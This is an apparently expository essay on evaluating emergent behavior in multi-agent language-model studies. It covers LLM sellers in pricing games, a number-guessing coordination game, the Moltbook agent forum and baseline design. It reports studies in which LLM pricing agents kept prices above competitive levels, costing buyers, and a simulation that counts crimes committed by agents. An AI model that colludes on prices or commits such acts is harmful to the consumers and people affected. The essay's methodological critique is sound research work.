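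Lee observed what happened when sellers undercut each other of their own accord. Four inexpensive models, one each from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, played in groups of four for 200 periods, with 20 runs for each combination. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 on the collusion index and groups of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.72. In the first 30 periods, sellers using these two models cut their prices after about half of new undercuts. After that, they did so only about one time in five, and more than a third of them never changed their price again.

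The Gemini sellers' pricing looks more like getting stuck than like a cartel that polices its members. They always opened at 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. In 4 of 20 all-Gemini markets, they stayed there and earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition, whereas a real cartel would have lowered its price. In their notes, the sellers described staying at 3.00 as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

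The agents do pay attention to their rivals, however. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, the two changes that lowered prices most were hiding the rival's price and replacing the full price history with a summary. Neither change would affect random sellers.

The results also depend on the rival. Fish and colleagues found that an agent with the profit prompt charged less when its rival had the prompt that mentioned lower prices. In Lee's markets, two Claude sellers and two Gemini sellers together scored 0.92, while two Claude sellers with two GPT-5 nano sellers scored −0.04. Bichler and colleagues matched one of their price-setting agents against a learning program that priced a step or two below it. The program took 71 percent of the profits, and the agent kept its high price for about 200 periods before giving up, much longer than an agent ready to punish undercutting would have waited.

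In one setup, a short rule accounts for most of the agents' behavior. Bichler and colleagues had some agents choose a range of prices every 25 periods, using only a summary of their own results. They wrote a rule that keeps most of its previous choices, favors recently profitable prices, and raises prices cautiously. It came closer to these agents' final prices than any other rule they tried. It can't explain the behavior of agents that saw their rivals' full price history, kept prices high, and briefly undercut those rivals to win sales. Those agents are better candidates for something resembling strategy.

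### Buyers pay either way

In the example with two random firms, buyers get half the benefit they would get under competition, even though the firms have not colluded. Fish and colleagues therefore use a broad definition of algorithmic collusion, which covers any outcome where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without human design. Stuck learners count as colluding by that definition. The economist Joseph Harrington would instead identify collusion by strategies that reward and punish. *Learning to Charge More* points out that tests for punishment can miss stuck learners, and that stuck learners generally break no law, because the law requires an agreement.

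The two definitions suit different purposes. Someone who wants to know whether the agents are cooperating, or whom to prosecute, needs evidence about strategies. Someone who wants to protect buyers should look at prices, and even the collusion index can mislead them. Lee's groups of GPT-5 nano sellers scored −0.15, which suggests fierce competition, even though their average price was 2.62, well above the 2.05 that a cartel would have charged. Their profits were low because so many customers had stopped buying.

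## Coordination and social structure compared with shuffled records

A random seller is easy to program because it only has to pick a price. A random member of a social network would have to write posts, and comparing language models with a random word generator would teach us little. Researchers can instead take the records of what the agents did and shuffle one detail, such as which agent took each action or when. Ecologists did much the same when they swapped species between islands in their records. If a measure stays the same after the shuffle, it didn't depend on the link between the actions and the shuffled detail.

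### A guessing game for ten agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this method to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether their total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many others are playing.

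Agents that all use the same strategy usually can't win. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 123, and every agent uses binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15 and 13, and then they are stuck, because ten 12s make 120 and ten 13s make 130. To reach 123 they need a mixture, such as seven 12s and three 13s.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search. The second prompt also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told agents to consider what others might guess and "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group." Success rates did not differ significantly among the prompts.

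If agents take on complementary roles under the third prompt, they are at least partly following instructions. They may also misread the game, as many models did in the naming game when they mistook a whole population for a single opponent. In a later run with Qwen3, agents that had been told 8 was too low and 9 too high repeatedly puzzled over the lack of a whole number between them and did not conclude that the other agents had changed their guesses.

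### Information that only the group has

Riedl looked for synergy to tell a coordinated group from ten separate guessers. Synergy is information that several sources give together but none gives alone. Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and a light goes on exactly when the coins differ, a rule called "exclusive or", or XOR. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the light, but seeing both lets you predict it with certainty, so the whole bit of information is synergy. If the coins always matched and the light went on for heads, either coin would be enough to predict it, and the information would be redundant.

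The main test applies this idea to the whole group:

score = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one quantity by knowing another. V is the group's error, its total minus the target, and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. The analysis classifies each value of V and Xₖ as high or low. The first term measures how well the group's error in one round predicts its error in the next, and the sum measures how well the agents' separate guesses predict that same next-round error.

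A positive score counts as a sign of synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out. If ten agents swing between high and low in unison, the group's error predicts its next error perfectly, which contributes 1 bit. Each agent's guess also predicts that error perfectly, so ten bits are subtracted and the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

A positive score doesn't prove coordination either. Suppose the target is 250, ten agents guess at random, and the feedback makes all of them move far enough to reverse the error. The group's error again predicts the next one perfectly. But one agent's high or low guess matches the direction of the group's error only about 61 percent of the time, so it provides less than 0.04 bits of information. The score is therefore about 0.6, even though every agent responded only to the feedback.

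Real scores also need a comparison because short records make mutual information look larger than it is. Riedl used two kinds of shuffle, shown here for three agents:

| Round | Real guesses | Guesses shuffled within each round | Third agent's guesses shifted by a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 + 8 + 12 = 25 | 12 + 5 + 8 = 25 | 5 + 8 + 11 = 24 |
| 2 | 6 + 7 + 13 = 26 | 7 + 13 + 6 = 26 | 6 + 7 + 12 = 25 |
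| 3 | 5 + 9 + 11 = 25 | 9 + 5 + 11 = 25 | 5 + 9 + 13 = 27 |

The row shuffle (third column) keeps each round's total but breaks the link between agents and guesses, so the third agent no longer consistently guesses high. The column shuffle (last column) keeps each agent's sequence of guesses but breaks its timing relative to the other agents.

However, the paper describes the column shuffle in two ways. The main text describes shifts like the one in the table, while the appendix describes moving blocks of rounds for all agents together. Moving blocks keeps the agents aligned with one another but breaks up each agent's habits and its response to feedback. With this version, agents could beat the shuffle through habit alone, without coordinating.

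### Few significant groups, but a significant total

About 3.5 percent of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on the main test, less than the 5 percent expected by chance. Yet when Riedl combined the p-values with Fisher's method, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and for each prompt.

Both results can hold because Fisher's method uses every p-value, including those far above 0.05. It sums their logarithms to test whether the p-values, as a set, are lower than expected by chance. If all 200 groups with one prompt had a p-value of 0.18, none would be significant alone, but the combined p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁶.

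The appendix suggests that many groups differed slightly from their shuffled records. In the raw data, at least three quarters of the groups scored above the median of their own shuffles, where chance would put half. The median margin was only 0.19, and it fell to 0.07 after Riedl removed steady trends over time. Individual groups seldom stood out, probably because their records were short and shuffles of a short record vary widely. About 23 percent of games ended before the tenth round.

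The evidence suggests a slight shift in most groups, with no sign that a few groups coordinated strongly. The shuffling itself could also cause this shift. Fisher's method assumes that groups without synergy would have evenly spread p-values. If shuffling slightly lowers scores for a reason other than removing synergy, such as breaking the response to feedback, the same small error in 600 groups adds up to a tiny combined p-value.

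A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had almost the same share of p-values below 0.05, 3.3 percent, but a combined p-value of 1, so little can be concluded from that share alone. The combined value is also unusual, because without any effect a value very near 1 is as rare as one very near 0. Most of these groups must have scored below their shuffles. The penalty for acting in unison may explain this, since the groups usually got stuck swinging between too high and too low.

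A model that wins more often doesn't necessarily show stronger evidence of synergy either. With every prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash won more often than the three other models in the follow-up experiments, but its combined p-value on the main test was 0.66.

### Baselines without coordination

Riedl also built a baseline of agents that follow binary search exactly and ignore one another. They win only when the target is divisible by the group size. The main score was still positive in most groups after Riedl subtracted these agents' behavior from the real records.

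This baseline deals with part of the feedback problem, but its agents all guess alike, so it doesn't measure what independent agents with some randomness in their guesses would score. The example with random guesses suggests their score could be well above zero. Simulating ten such agents, each reacting only to "too high" or "too low", would be a harder test.

The choice of baseline mattered more for a second measure, called emergence capacity. It takes two agents at a time and asks how much synergy their current guesses carry about their next pair of guesses. About 32 percent of groups were significant on this measure, far more than chance would give. The share was lowest, at 18 percent, for agents told to think about the others. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, the p-values were:

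| Prompt | After removing steady time trends | After removing the binary-search baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Personas | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Personas, and think about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

With the first correction, every prompt except the last shows synergy, and with the second, only the last does. Riedl prefers the second because it removes the effect of agents following feedback independently. That is a good reason, but 0.025 is modest evidence when it is the best of three results.

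This measure can also report synergy between agents that have never interacted. Suppose two agents have no contact, and each repeats its last choice, high or low, 90 percent of the time. Each agent's current choice gives 0.53 bits of information about the next pair of choices, all of it about that agent's own next choice. Both definitions of redundancy in the study nevertheless count these 0.53 bits as shared, because the two amounts are equal, and then need another 0.53 bits of synergy to reach the total of 1.06. Shifting one agent's record in time would reveal the error, since the score would stay the same, but moving blocks of rounds for both agents would not, because it would break up their habits and lower the score.

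The link to performance is also weak. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group won, though the two together did. A test of whether the third prompt helped groups win by raising synergy gave a p-value of 0.053.

### Should synergy define emergence?

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose synergy as the general criterion for emergence. Under their proposal, a system's behavior is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This would give people who disagree about emergence something to measure and make claims of emergence falsifiable.

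The criterion rests on partial information decomposition, which splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergy

Researchers can measure the total information that two sources provide and the information each provides alone. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so they have to choose a definition for one of the parts, usually redundancy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the properties people want from such a definition are incompatible, and that no definition is best for every purpose.

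The choice affects the answer directly. Solving the equations gives

synergy = total − first source alone − second source alone + redundancy

so a definition that finds more redundancy also finds more synergy. Riedl describes one definition as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but by this formula it would overestimate synergy too.

The number of parts in a full decomposition also grows so fast that computing them all becomes impractical with six or more sources. For ten agents, researchers have to use pairs, triplets or summary scores instead. Riedl and Rosas reply that simpler measures are flawed too, because they mix synergy with redundancy, and that the decomposition's vocabulary is useful even when nobody can compute every part.

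A more basic objection is that synergy captures division of labor better than agreement, so the criterion leaves out some of the best examples of emergence. Once a group in the naming game has settled on M, any one member's choice is enough to identify the group's convention. The information is entirely redundant, so the convention isn't emergent by this standard, even though it arose from local interaction and nobody imposed it.

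Synergy also doesn't show that agents are thinking about each other. The two coins and the light reach the maximum synergy possible for two binary sources without any thinking. Riedl makes the same point, noting that simple learning agents and basic models of contagion also produce such structure.

### Moltbook, a network that nobody can rerun

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that regularly prompts an agent to carry out a list of tasks. Within days, posts about machine consciousness, a crab-themed religion and the end of humanity had made the site famous.

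It was not clear who had written the posts on Moltbook. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that security researchers traced the site's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts, and that journalists found a way for people to post as any agent. Researchers can't rerun Moltbook with simpler agents, so they have compared it with human platforms or with shuffled versions of its records.

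Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, examined Moltbook's first three and a half days. In the network of replies, agents were on average only 2.91 steps apart, and an agent's contacts had often replied to each other. Network scientists call this combination a "small world", and human social networks have it too.

Holtz warns that short paths between agents aren't evidence of social interaction, and a rough calculation supports this. In a random network, the average distance between members is about the logarithm of the number of members divided by the logarithm of the average number of contacts. With Moltbook's 5,981 agents and about 21 contacts each, that gives 2.85. Randomly placed ties would therefore produce short paths too. A single program that leaves the same comment under every post would put all the posters within two steps of each other, even if no agent read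 anything.

Random ties can't explain how often an agent's contacts were also each other's contacts. Random ties would connect two of an agent's contacts less than 1 percent of the time, but the average across agents was 47 percent. A few very active accounts can raise this average. For example, an agent whose only contacts are two prolific commenters scores 100 percent if either has ever replied to the other. When Holtz counted every trio of an agent and two of its contacts equally, instead of averaging over agents, the figure was 4.3 percent.

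More direct signs of conversation were rare. Most comments (93.5 percent) received no reply, and 34 percent of messages were exact copies of others.

### Rewiring the network

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) used a stricter null model. It randomly rewired the network of 17,417 accounts but kept the number of accounts that each one replied to and received replies from, much as ecologists kept the row and column totals. Comparing the real network with the rewired one excludes patterns that exist only because some accounts are far more active than others.

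The share of accounts in the largest connected group was about the same after rewiring, so activity levels alone can explain it. Compared with the rewired networks, the real one was more clustered and more clearly divided into communities, and its busy accounts were more likely to connect with quiet ones. Something besides activity levels must produce these differences, but it need not be friendship or shared interests, since agents that read the same section of the site at the same hour would also form clusters.

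Almost every pattern of three connected accounts, including closed triangles, was rarer than in the rewired networks. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because fewer closed triangles should make clustering lower rather than higher. The conflict may arise because Hou and Ji counted these patterns in a random sample of 5,000 accounts but measured clustering on the full network.

Reciprocity, the share of ties that go both ways, can look low or high depending on the comparison. Li found that only 1.09 percent of ties were reciprocated, against 20 to 30 percent in typical human networks. But 371 pairs of agents had commented on each other's posts, about 80 times the four or five pairs expected if the same number of ties were scattered evenly at random. In the network that Hou and Ji studied, patterns with two-way ties were rarer than in rewired versions of the network, so agents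 returned replies less often than their activity alone would predict.

The figure also depends on what counts as a tie. Holtz included replies to comments and found 19.7 percent. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, counted only comments on posts and found about 1 percent. Under their definition, a reciprocal tie requires both accounts to have posted and commented, which only 4,032 of the 15,083 accounts in their data had done.

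### Do the agents learn from one another?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether participating in Moltbook changes its members. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, with similar numbers for posts on similar subjects. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent, identified the three with the most upvotes and the three with the fewest, and measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved toward the popular ones.

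For comparison, the researchers shuffled the votes among the ten posts and measured again. The real and shuffled results were almost identical, so the agents apparently didn't adjust to what the community liked.

A second test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on somebody's post with the 20 it wrote afterward. If the comment reflected influence, the later posts should be closer in meaning to that post than the earlier ones were. On average, the later posts were no closer to that post than to random posts from the same day. Using the same day matters because news could make everyone's posts more alike without anyone influencing anyone else.

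The first test works only if the posts' scores differ. If all ten posts have a score of zero, shuffling the scores changes nothing, and the test can't detect learning. This may have happened often, because votes on Moltbook were extremely concentrated on a few posts. The finding is therefore consistent with agents that ignore feedback and with agents that seldom receive any.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*, reporting from a month of data that agents respond strongly to upvotes. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60 percent among the agents with the highest total scores and fell to about 35 percent further down the ranking.

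They didn't compare this with shuffled votes, and chance alone would produce part of the pattern. If an agent has written n posts, and its most popular one is equally likely to be any of them, then on average (n − 1)/(2n) of its posts come after the most popular one. That is 33 percent for an agent with three posts and 48 percent for one with 30. Agents with low scores have usually posted less, so their share would be lower even if nobody cared about votes. The 60 percent is higher than chance would produce under this assumption, but it could also arise if posts from the site's first days attracted the most votes.

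Feng and colleagues used a shuffle to test whether agents write about what their profiles describe. They paired posts and comments with the profiles of random agents and set a similarity cutoff that only 5 percent of these random pairs exceeded. With the true profiles, 5.83 percent of posts and 11.03 percent of comments exceeded it. An agent's profile is therefore almost unrelated to its posts and only weakly related to its comments.

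They also report that in 71 percent of cases, an agent's posts drifted away from its profile after its most popular post. But posts generally became less similar to the profile over the first week. A fair test would split each agent's history at a randomly chosen post and check whether the drift after that post was smaller.

### Were people behind it?

Li tried to separate human influence from autonomous behavior by the timing of posts. An agent that OpenClaw wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while an agent that its owner prompts by hand should post irregularly. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 percent as autonomous (values below 0.5) and 54.8 percent as human-influenced (values above 1).

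Li did not compare these values with randomly timed posting, which gives a coefficient of about 1, at the "human" cutoff. The median account scored 1.08. A regular schedule doesn't guarantee a low value, because an agent can wake up and decide not to post. If it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient is √(1 − p). To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. An autonomous agent that posts on one visit in ten scores 0.95, and it could score above 1 if its owner switches the computer off at night.

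Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral topics, including the crab religion and claims of consciousness, began with a clearly autonomous account. The timing method could classify the first poster for only four of them. Four accounts picked at random from the data would have a 51 percent chance of including no autonomous ones, because few accounts are autonomous. The timing of the first posters is therefore weak evidence that people wrote these posts, though they may well have.

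An outage provided a second test. Li says Moltbook was offline for 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. Agents needed new credentials afterward. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that people returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes a high share of regular accounts over the following days to autonomous agents returning before their owners. Both figures could be right because they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. Li also had no set of posts known to be human or autonomous to check the method against.

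The evidence of coordination is much better for a group of four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments Li had collected by early February. They usually commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared, and the typical gap between two of them on the same post was 12 seconds. If each had arrived independently after a random delay averaging 12 minutes, that gap would have been about 8 minutes. A shared script explains the 12-second gap far better than similar interests do.

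Some behavior that looked like culture probably came from the site's own instructions. Holtz suggested that the phrase "my human", which appeared about once every eleven messages, had emerged as a norm among the agents. Li found the likely source in a file that Moltbook gives to every agent, which includes the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today."

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed Moltbook for 40 days and used six changes to these files as natural experiments. Agents' behavior shifted at once when Moltbook imposed a limit or added a step to the list that agents carry out on each visit. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became one of those steps. When Moltbook redesigned the list in March, daily posts fell by half.

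This is better evidence of causation than a comparison with Reddit, because the site and most of its agents stayed the same while the instructions changed. It also supports the view that the rules of a setting produce much of its agents' behavior.

### Crimes in a simulated world

Shuffled records are less useful when the claim is about how often something happens. *Emergence World* (2026), for example, counts the crimes committed by agents built on different models, and shuffling who did what would leave the total unchanged. A random agent can serve as the baseline here, because it can pick from the same list of tools without having to write anything sensible.

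Agents that choose tools at random can commit many crimes. Suppose a simulated town offers 100 tools, five of which count as crimes, and ten agents take 1,000 actions each. Random choice would produce about 500 crimes, give or take 22. If the designer offered only 50 tools and kept the same five crimes, it would produce about 1,000. A total of 500 in the first town would therefore not show that the agents had any inclination toward crime, while a total of 20 would show that they avoided it.

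Differences between models are still informative without this control. If two models act in the same town with the same tools, choosing actions at random would give both the same expected crime rate, so the list of tools can't explain why one commits 20 crimes and the other 500. The comparison should use crimes per action, because a population that dies out early has fewer chances to offend. It also needs repeated runs, because one early theft can set off a chain of revenge and make a single run unrepresentative.

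Even a reliable difference could have an uninteresting cause. One model may use a tool called "steal" less often because of its name, while another model's choices depend more on what the tool does. A researcher could test this by giving the tools neutral names and running the town again.

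## How to choose and report a baseline for a given claim

Which baseline is useful depends on the exact claim. Suppose a researcher reports that twelve language-model agents sharing a water tank developed a norm of restraint. The tank holds 1,000 liters and starts half full. In each of 30 rounds, every agent may take from 0 to 10 whole liters, and then 60 liters flow back in. Agents see the water level and everyone's previous take, and they can send messages. The prompt doesn't mention saving water. In the first run, the average take fell from 6 liters in the first ten rounds to 4 in the last ten, and several agents wrote about taking only a fair share.

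### Turning the claim into measurements

"Restraint" means that agents take less than they could, and "developed" means that they take less over time. "Norm" means that they also expect restraint from one another and react when somebody ignores it. A low average take supports only the claim of restraint.

The main measure here is the fall in the average take between the first ten rounds and the last ten. To test for a norm, the researcher adds ten rounds in which a script controls one agent and draws 10 liters each round, then records how much the others take and whether they object.

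The researcher should choose both measures before collecting data, and shouldn't count the first run as evidence, because it suggested the claim. Picking the most striking of several runs causes the same problem. If ten societies behave at random, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one passes a test at the 5 percent significance level.

### The comparison societies

| Comparison | Fall in average take | Reaction to the heavy user | What a clear difference from it rules out |
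|---|---|---|---|
| Random takes from 0 to 10 liters | 0, give or take 0.4 | None | The limits and chance as the whole explanation |
| Random takes, matched to the model's overall frequencies | 0 on average | None | A fixed taste for certain amounts |
| Reciprocating rule | 1.8 | Others take more | This form of imitation |
| Language model without messages | Must be measured | Must be measured | That messages make no difference |
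| Language model without memory | Must be measured | Must be measured | That agents react only to what they currently see |

Random agents take 5 liters each on average, or 60 in total, which is the amount that flows back in. Their tank will usually be about half full after 30 rounds. Agents that always take 10 liters empty it in the eighth round, so a tank that survives shows only that the agents weren't as greedy as possible. The fall of 2 liters is better evidence because it is almost five standard deviations from what random agents would produce.

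The frequency-matched agents draw their takes at random from the language model's own record. Their overall average matches the model's by construction, so they can't test a claim about that average. They are more useful when the evidence is agreement, because agents that share a fixed preference will often match without influencing one another, and this could be mistaken for a norm. It is safer to use frequencies from the first round, before the agents have influenced one another, because later frequencies may already include the influence being tested (the Narcissus effect).

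Under the reciprocating rule, agents start at 6 liters and then take 2 percent less than the group's previous average, rounding up or down at random. Their average falls by 1.8 liters, close to the 2 liters in the example, although fairness is not part of the rule.

Including a heavy user can help distinguish this rule from a norm. The other eleven reciprocators raise their takes from 3.3 liters to 6.2 within ten rounds, because the heavy user pulls up the average they copy. Agents with a norm should keep their takes low and object to the heavy user's. Low takes alone aren't enough to show a norm, since random agents don't react to the heavy user either. Forced price cuts help identify collusion for the same reason.

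A researcher can also compare a language model with a rule one step at a time. Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, did this for models of how opinions spread. They turned each agent's numerical opinion into a written post, let a language model read its neighbors' posts and respond, and converted the response back into a number. They measured how closely the language model followed the rule by the average gap between this number and the rule's. The gap depended heavily on the prompt, even on its whitespace. In the tank example, the researcher would show the language model and the rule the same history and compare their next takes, which would distinguish two processes that reach the same average in different ways.

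### Removing messages or memory

The last two comparisons keep the language model and take something away from it. The software framework in *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) can make this easier. It separates an agent's memory, tools and personal description, so a researcher can change one and leave the others alone.

If the average take still falls without messages, the agents didn't need to talk to start taking less. If it also falls without memory, they may just be reacting to the water level, which drops by 120 liters while they take 6 liters each per round for ten rounds.

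If the fall disappears without messages, communication may still not be the cause. Agents that exchange messages also write and read more text, and the extra text could change their behavior. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore ask for comparisons in which both systems get the same amount of computation.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, used agents that received briefs but had no discussion as a baseline. In each run, eight copies of a Qwen model received short briefs about how to divide a public budget. They filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of discussion. In each of two scenarios, the total change in their answers across five traits was about 0.92 points larger than in the baseline.

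In a third condition, agents made the same number of calls to the model but wrote only for themselves. Their answers shifted 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those of agents that only got the briefs. Private writing therefore reproduced about three quarters of the effect, and the remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Without the third condition, the whole shift would have seemed to come from social interaction. The tank study needs a similar control, in which agents write private notes instead of messages.

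### Counting societies

The unit of analysis in all these comparisons is the society. Agents that read one another's messages share a history, so a society of twelve agents that exchange a thousand messages counts as one observation, not twelve or a thousand.

Suppose chance in the first few takes decides whether a group settles near 3 liters or near 7. A researcher runs one society on each of two prompts and gets 3 liters with one and 7 with the other. A test comparing the twelve agents in one society with the twelve in the other would give a tiny p-value, even though two societies with the same prompt would differ this much half the time.

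If any two agents in a society have a correlation of ρ, then n agents are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones when estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve agents are worth 1.8. Five such societies contain 60 agents but are worth only about nine.

Results from Zheng, Luo and Luu show how much the choice of unit of analysis can affect a p-value. In one scenario, they compared agents that had both briefs and discussion with agents that had neither. The p-value was 0.002 when the test treated agents as separate observations and 0.055 when it compared whole runs. They conclude that each interacting population counts as one observation. This follows from the shared history of the agents in a population. The shift in the average answer doesn't prove it, because agents that wrote alone also shifted and remained independent.

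Even separate runs may not be independent, because they can share starting conditions. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) tested 36 combinations of model, topic and random seed, but used only three seeds. Each seed fixed the agents' dispositions and opening opinions, so the paper warns that the combinations are not independent replications.

Repeating one prompt many times has a similar limit. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Changing only the layout of an agent's description moved the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points. The same change moved another model's rate by 1 point. Thirty runs with one layout can give a precise estimate for that layout that is still misleading about the model. For the tank,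 running eight societies with each of five wordings would be more informative than running 40 societies with one.

### P-values from simulated societies

To test whether a baseline could have produced the observed fall, the researcher simulates m baseline societies and counts how many have a fall at least as large. If that number is b, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator counts the observed society along with the simulated ones. If the baseline process had produced all of them, the observed society would be equally likely to hold any place in the ranking. With 99 simulated societies, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/100, even if none of them comes close to the observed fall. If three of them match or exceed it, p is 0.04. Without the added 1s, a researcher could simulate ten societies, find none with as large a fall, and report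 a p-value of zero.

This formula compares one society with single baseline societies. A researcher who has run 40 societies should compare the average of those 40 with the averages of simulated batches of 40 baseline societies. Scripted agents take little enough compute that simulating 9,999 batches is practical.

A researcher can compare two sets of language-model societies, such as those with and without messages, using a permutation test. The p-value is the share of all possible divisions of the results into two groups of the original sizes that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three societies in each set, there are only 20 divisions. The most extreme division and its mirror image both count, so a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. With four in each set, there are 70 divisions and the minimum is 0.029. Zheng, Luo and Luu had three runs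 per group in one of their checks, got exactly 0.10, and labeled the result exploratory.

Cost is the usual reason for having so few runs. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, estimated that a simulation in which 100 agents make 100,000 short calls to a model would cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1, at June 2025 prices. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of each combination, would take 1,000 runs. But twelve agents that each make one decision per round for 30 rounds need only 360 calls, plus those for messages, so researchers can usually afford to repeat a small society many times.

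### Showing that two societies behave alike

To claim that messages don't matter, a researcher needs an equivalence test, because a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two kinds of society are the same. The researcher first sets a margin, which is the largest difference too small to care about.

For the tank, the margin could be half a liter per agent per round. Across twelve agents, that adds up to 6 liters a round, a tenth of the inflow. The usual test is to calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference per agent and check whether all of it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 liters.

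Suppose the average fall is 0.1 liters larger with messages than without, and the standard deviation between societies is 0.8.

| Societies in each condition | 90 percent interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 to 0.7 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 40 | −0.2 to 0.4 | Equivalent within half a liter |
| 1,000 | 0.04 to 0.16 | A real difference, but too small to matter |

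The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results. A margin of 2 liters would make almost any two societies equivalent.

The invented study might produce these results with 40 societies in each condition. The average take fell by 2.0 liters, more than in any of 999 batches of random or frequency-matched societies (p = 0.001). The reciprocating rule predicted a fall of 1.8 liters, and removing messages made a difference of at most half a liter. When one agent began taking 10 liters, the others increased their own takes and seldom objected. The researcher could report that the agents came to take less, but not that they developed a norm.

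### What agent-based modelers learned

Social scientists simulated societies of rule-following agents for decades before language models, and had trouble showing that the results meant anything. Giorgio Fagiolo, Alessio Moneta and Paul Windrum reviewed the problem for economics in 2007. One difficulty is that the models are hard to compare, because researchers build each one for its own purpose. Larooij and Törnberg recall that other researchers could almost never replicate these models, and that some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs.

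Robert Sargent's standard of operational validity requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. For a simulation, meeting this standard requires evidence about the mechanism that the study is meant to explain. For example, a simulation that tests how a social network's algorithm affects its users gains little from evidence that the agents' posts read like human posts. Evidence that the agents share posts and form ties as people do would help more.

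Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 language-model simulations of human behavior. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behavior looked believable to a human judge or another language model. Only one used a comparison with another model as its main check. Most studies ran their simulation once. They describe only two systematic comparisons with conventional rule-based simulations.

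Other surveys found similar gaps:

- La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behavior. Only a few defined a clear way to measure it, and most described the most notable episodes.
- *The PIMMUR Principles* has separate figures for games about shared resources and public goods. Only 10.5 percent of those simulations kept most of the tested models from recognizing the experiment, and 29.6 percent compared the outcome with data on people.
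- *ODD+LLM* (2026) checked whether 28 published simulations gave enough detail for someone else to rebuild them. None reported the system fingerprint, a code that helps to identify which version of a commercial model produced the answers.

Some researchers do repeat their simulations properly. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated forum 30 times with different random seeds and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from Voat, a real forum similar to Reddit.

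La Malfa and colleagues also present the opposing view that emergence should be observed, as biologists observe flocks of birds, rather than benchmarked. Observation is a reasonable way to find a pattern, but it can't establish what caused it, and saying that agents "developed a norm" is a claim about causes.

### Tuned rules, silent agents and real harm

A researcher can tune a baseline to fit almost anything. In the tank example, a discount of 1 percent produces a fall of 1.0 liter, 2 percent produces 1.8, and 4 percent produces 2.8, so a researcher who has already seen the result can choose a discount that matches it. A researcher who wants to beat the baseline can just as easily choose one that fits badly. Larooij and Törnberg add that even a match obtained without such tuning shows only that a rule is sufficient to produce the result.

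One defense is to estimate the discount from the first ten rounds and use it to predict the last ten. Another is pattern-oriented modeling, which Volker Grimm and colleagues developed in ecology. Under this approach, a model must reproduce several patterns at once, preferably at different levels, without being retuned for each. The reciprocating rule would have to match the fall in the average, the differences among individual agents and the reaction to the heavy user with the same discount. Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum describe a related procedure, indirect calibration, which keeps only the parameter settings that reproduce a set of known facts.

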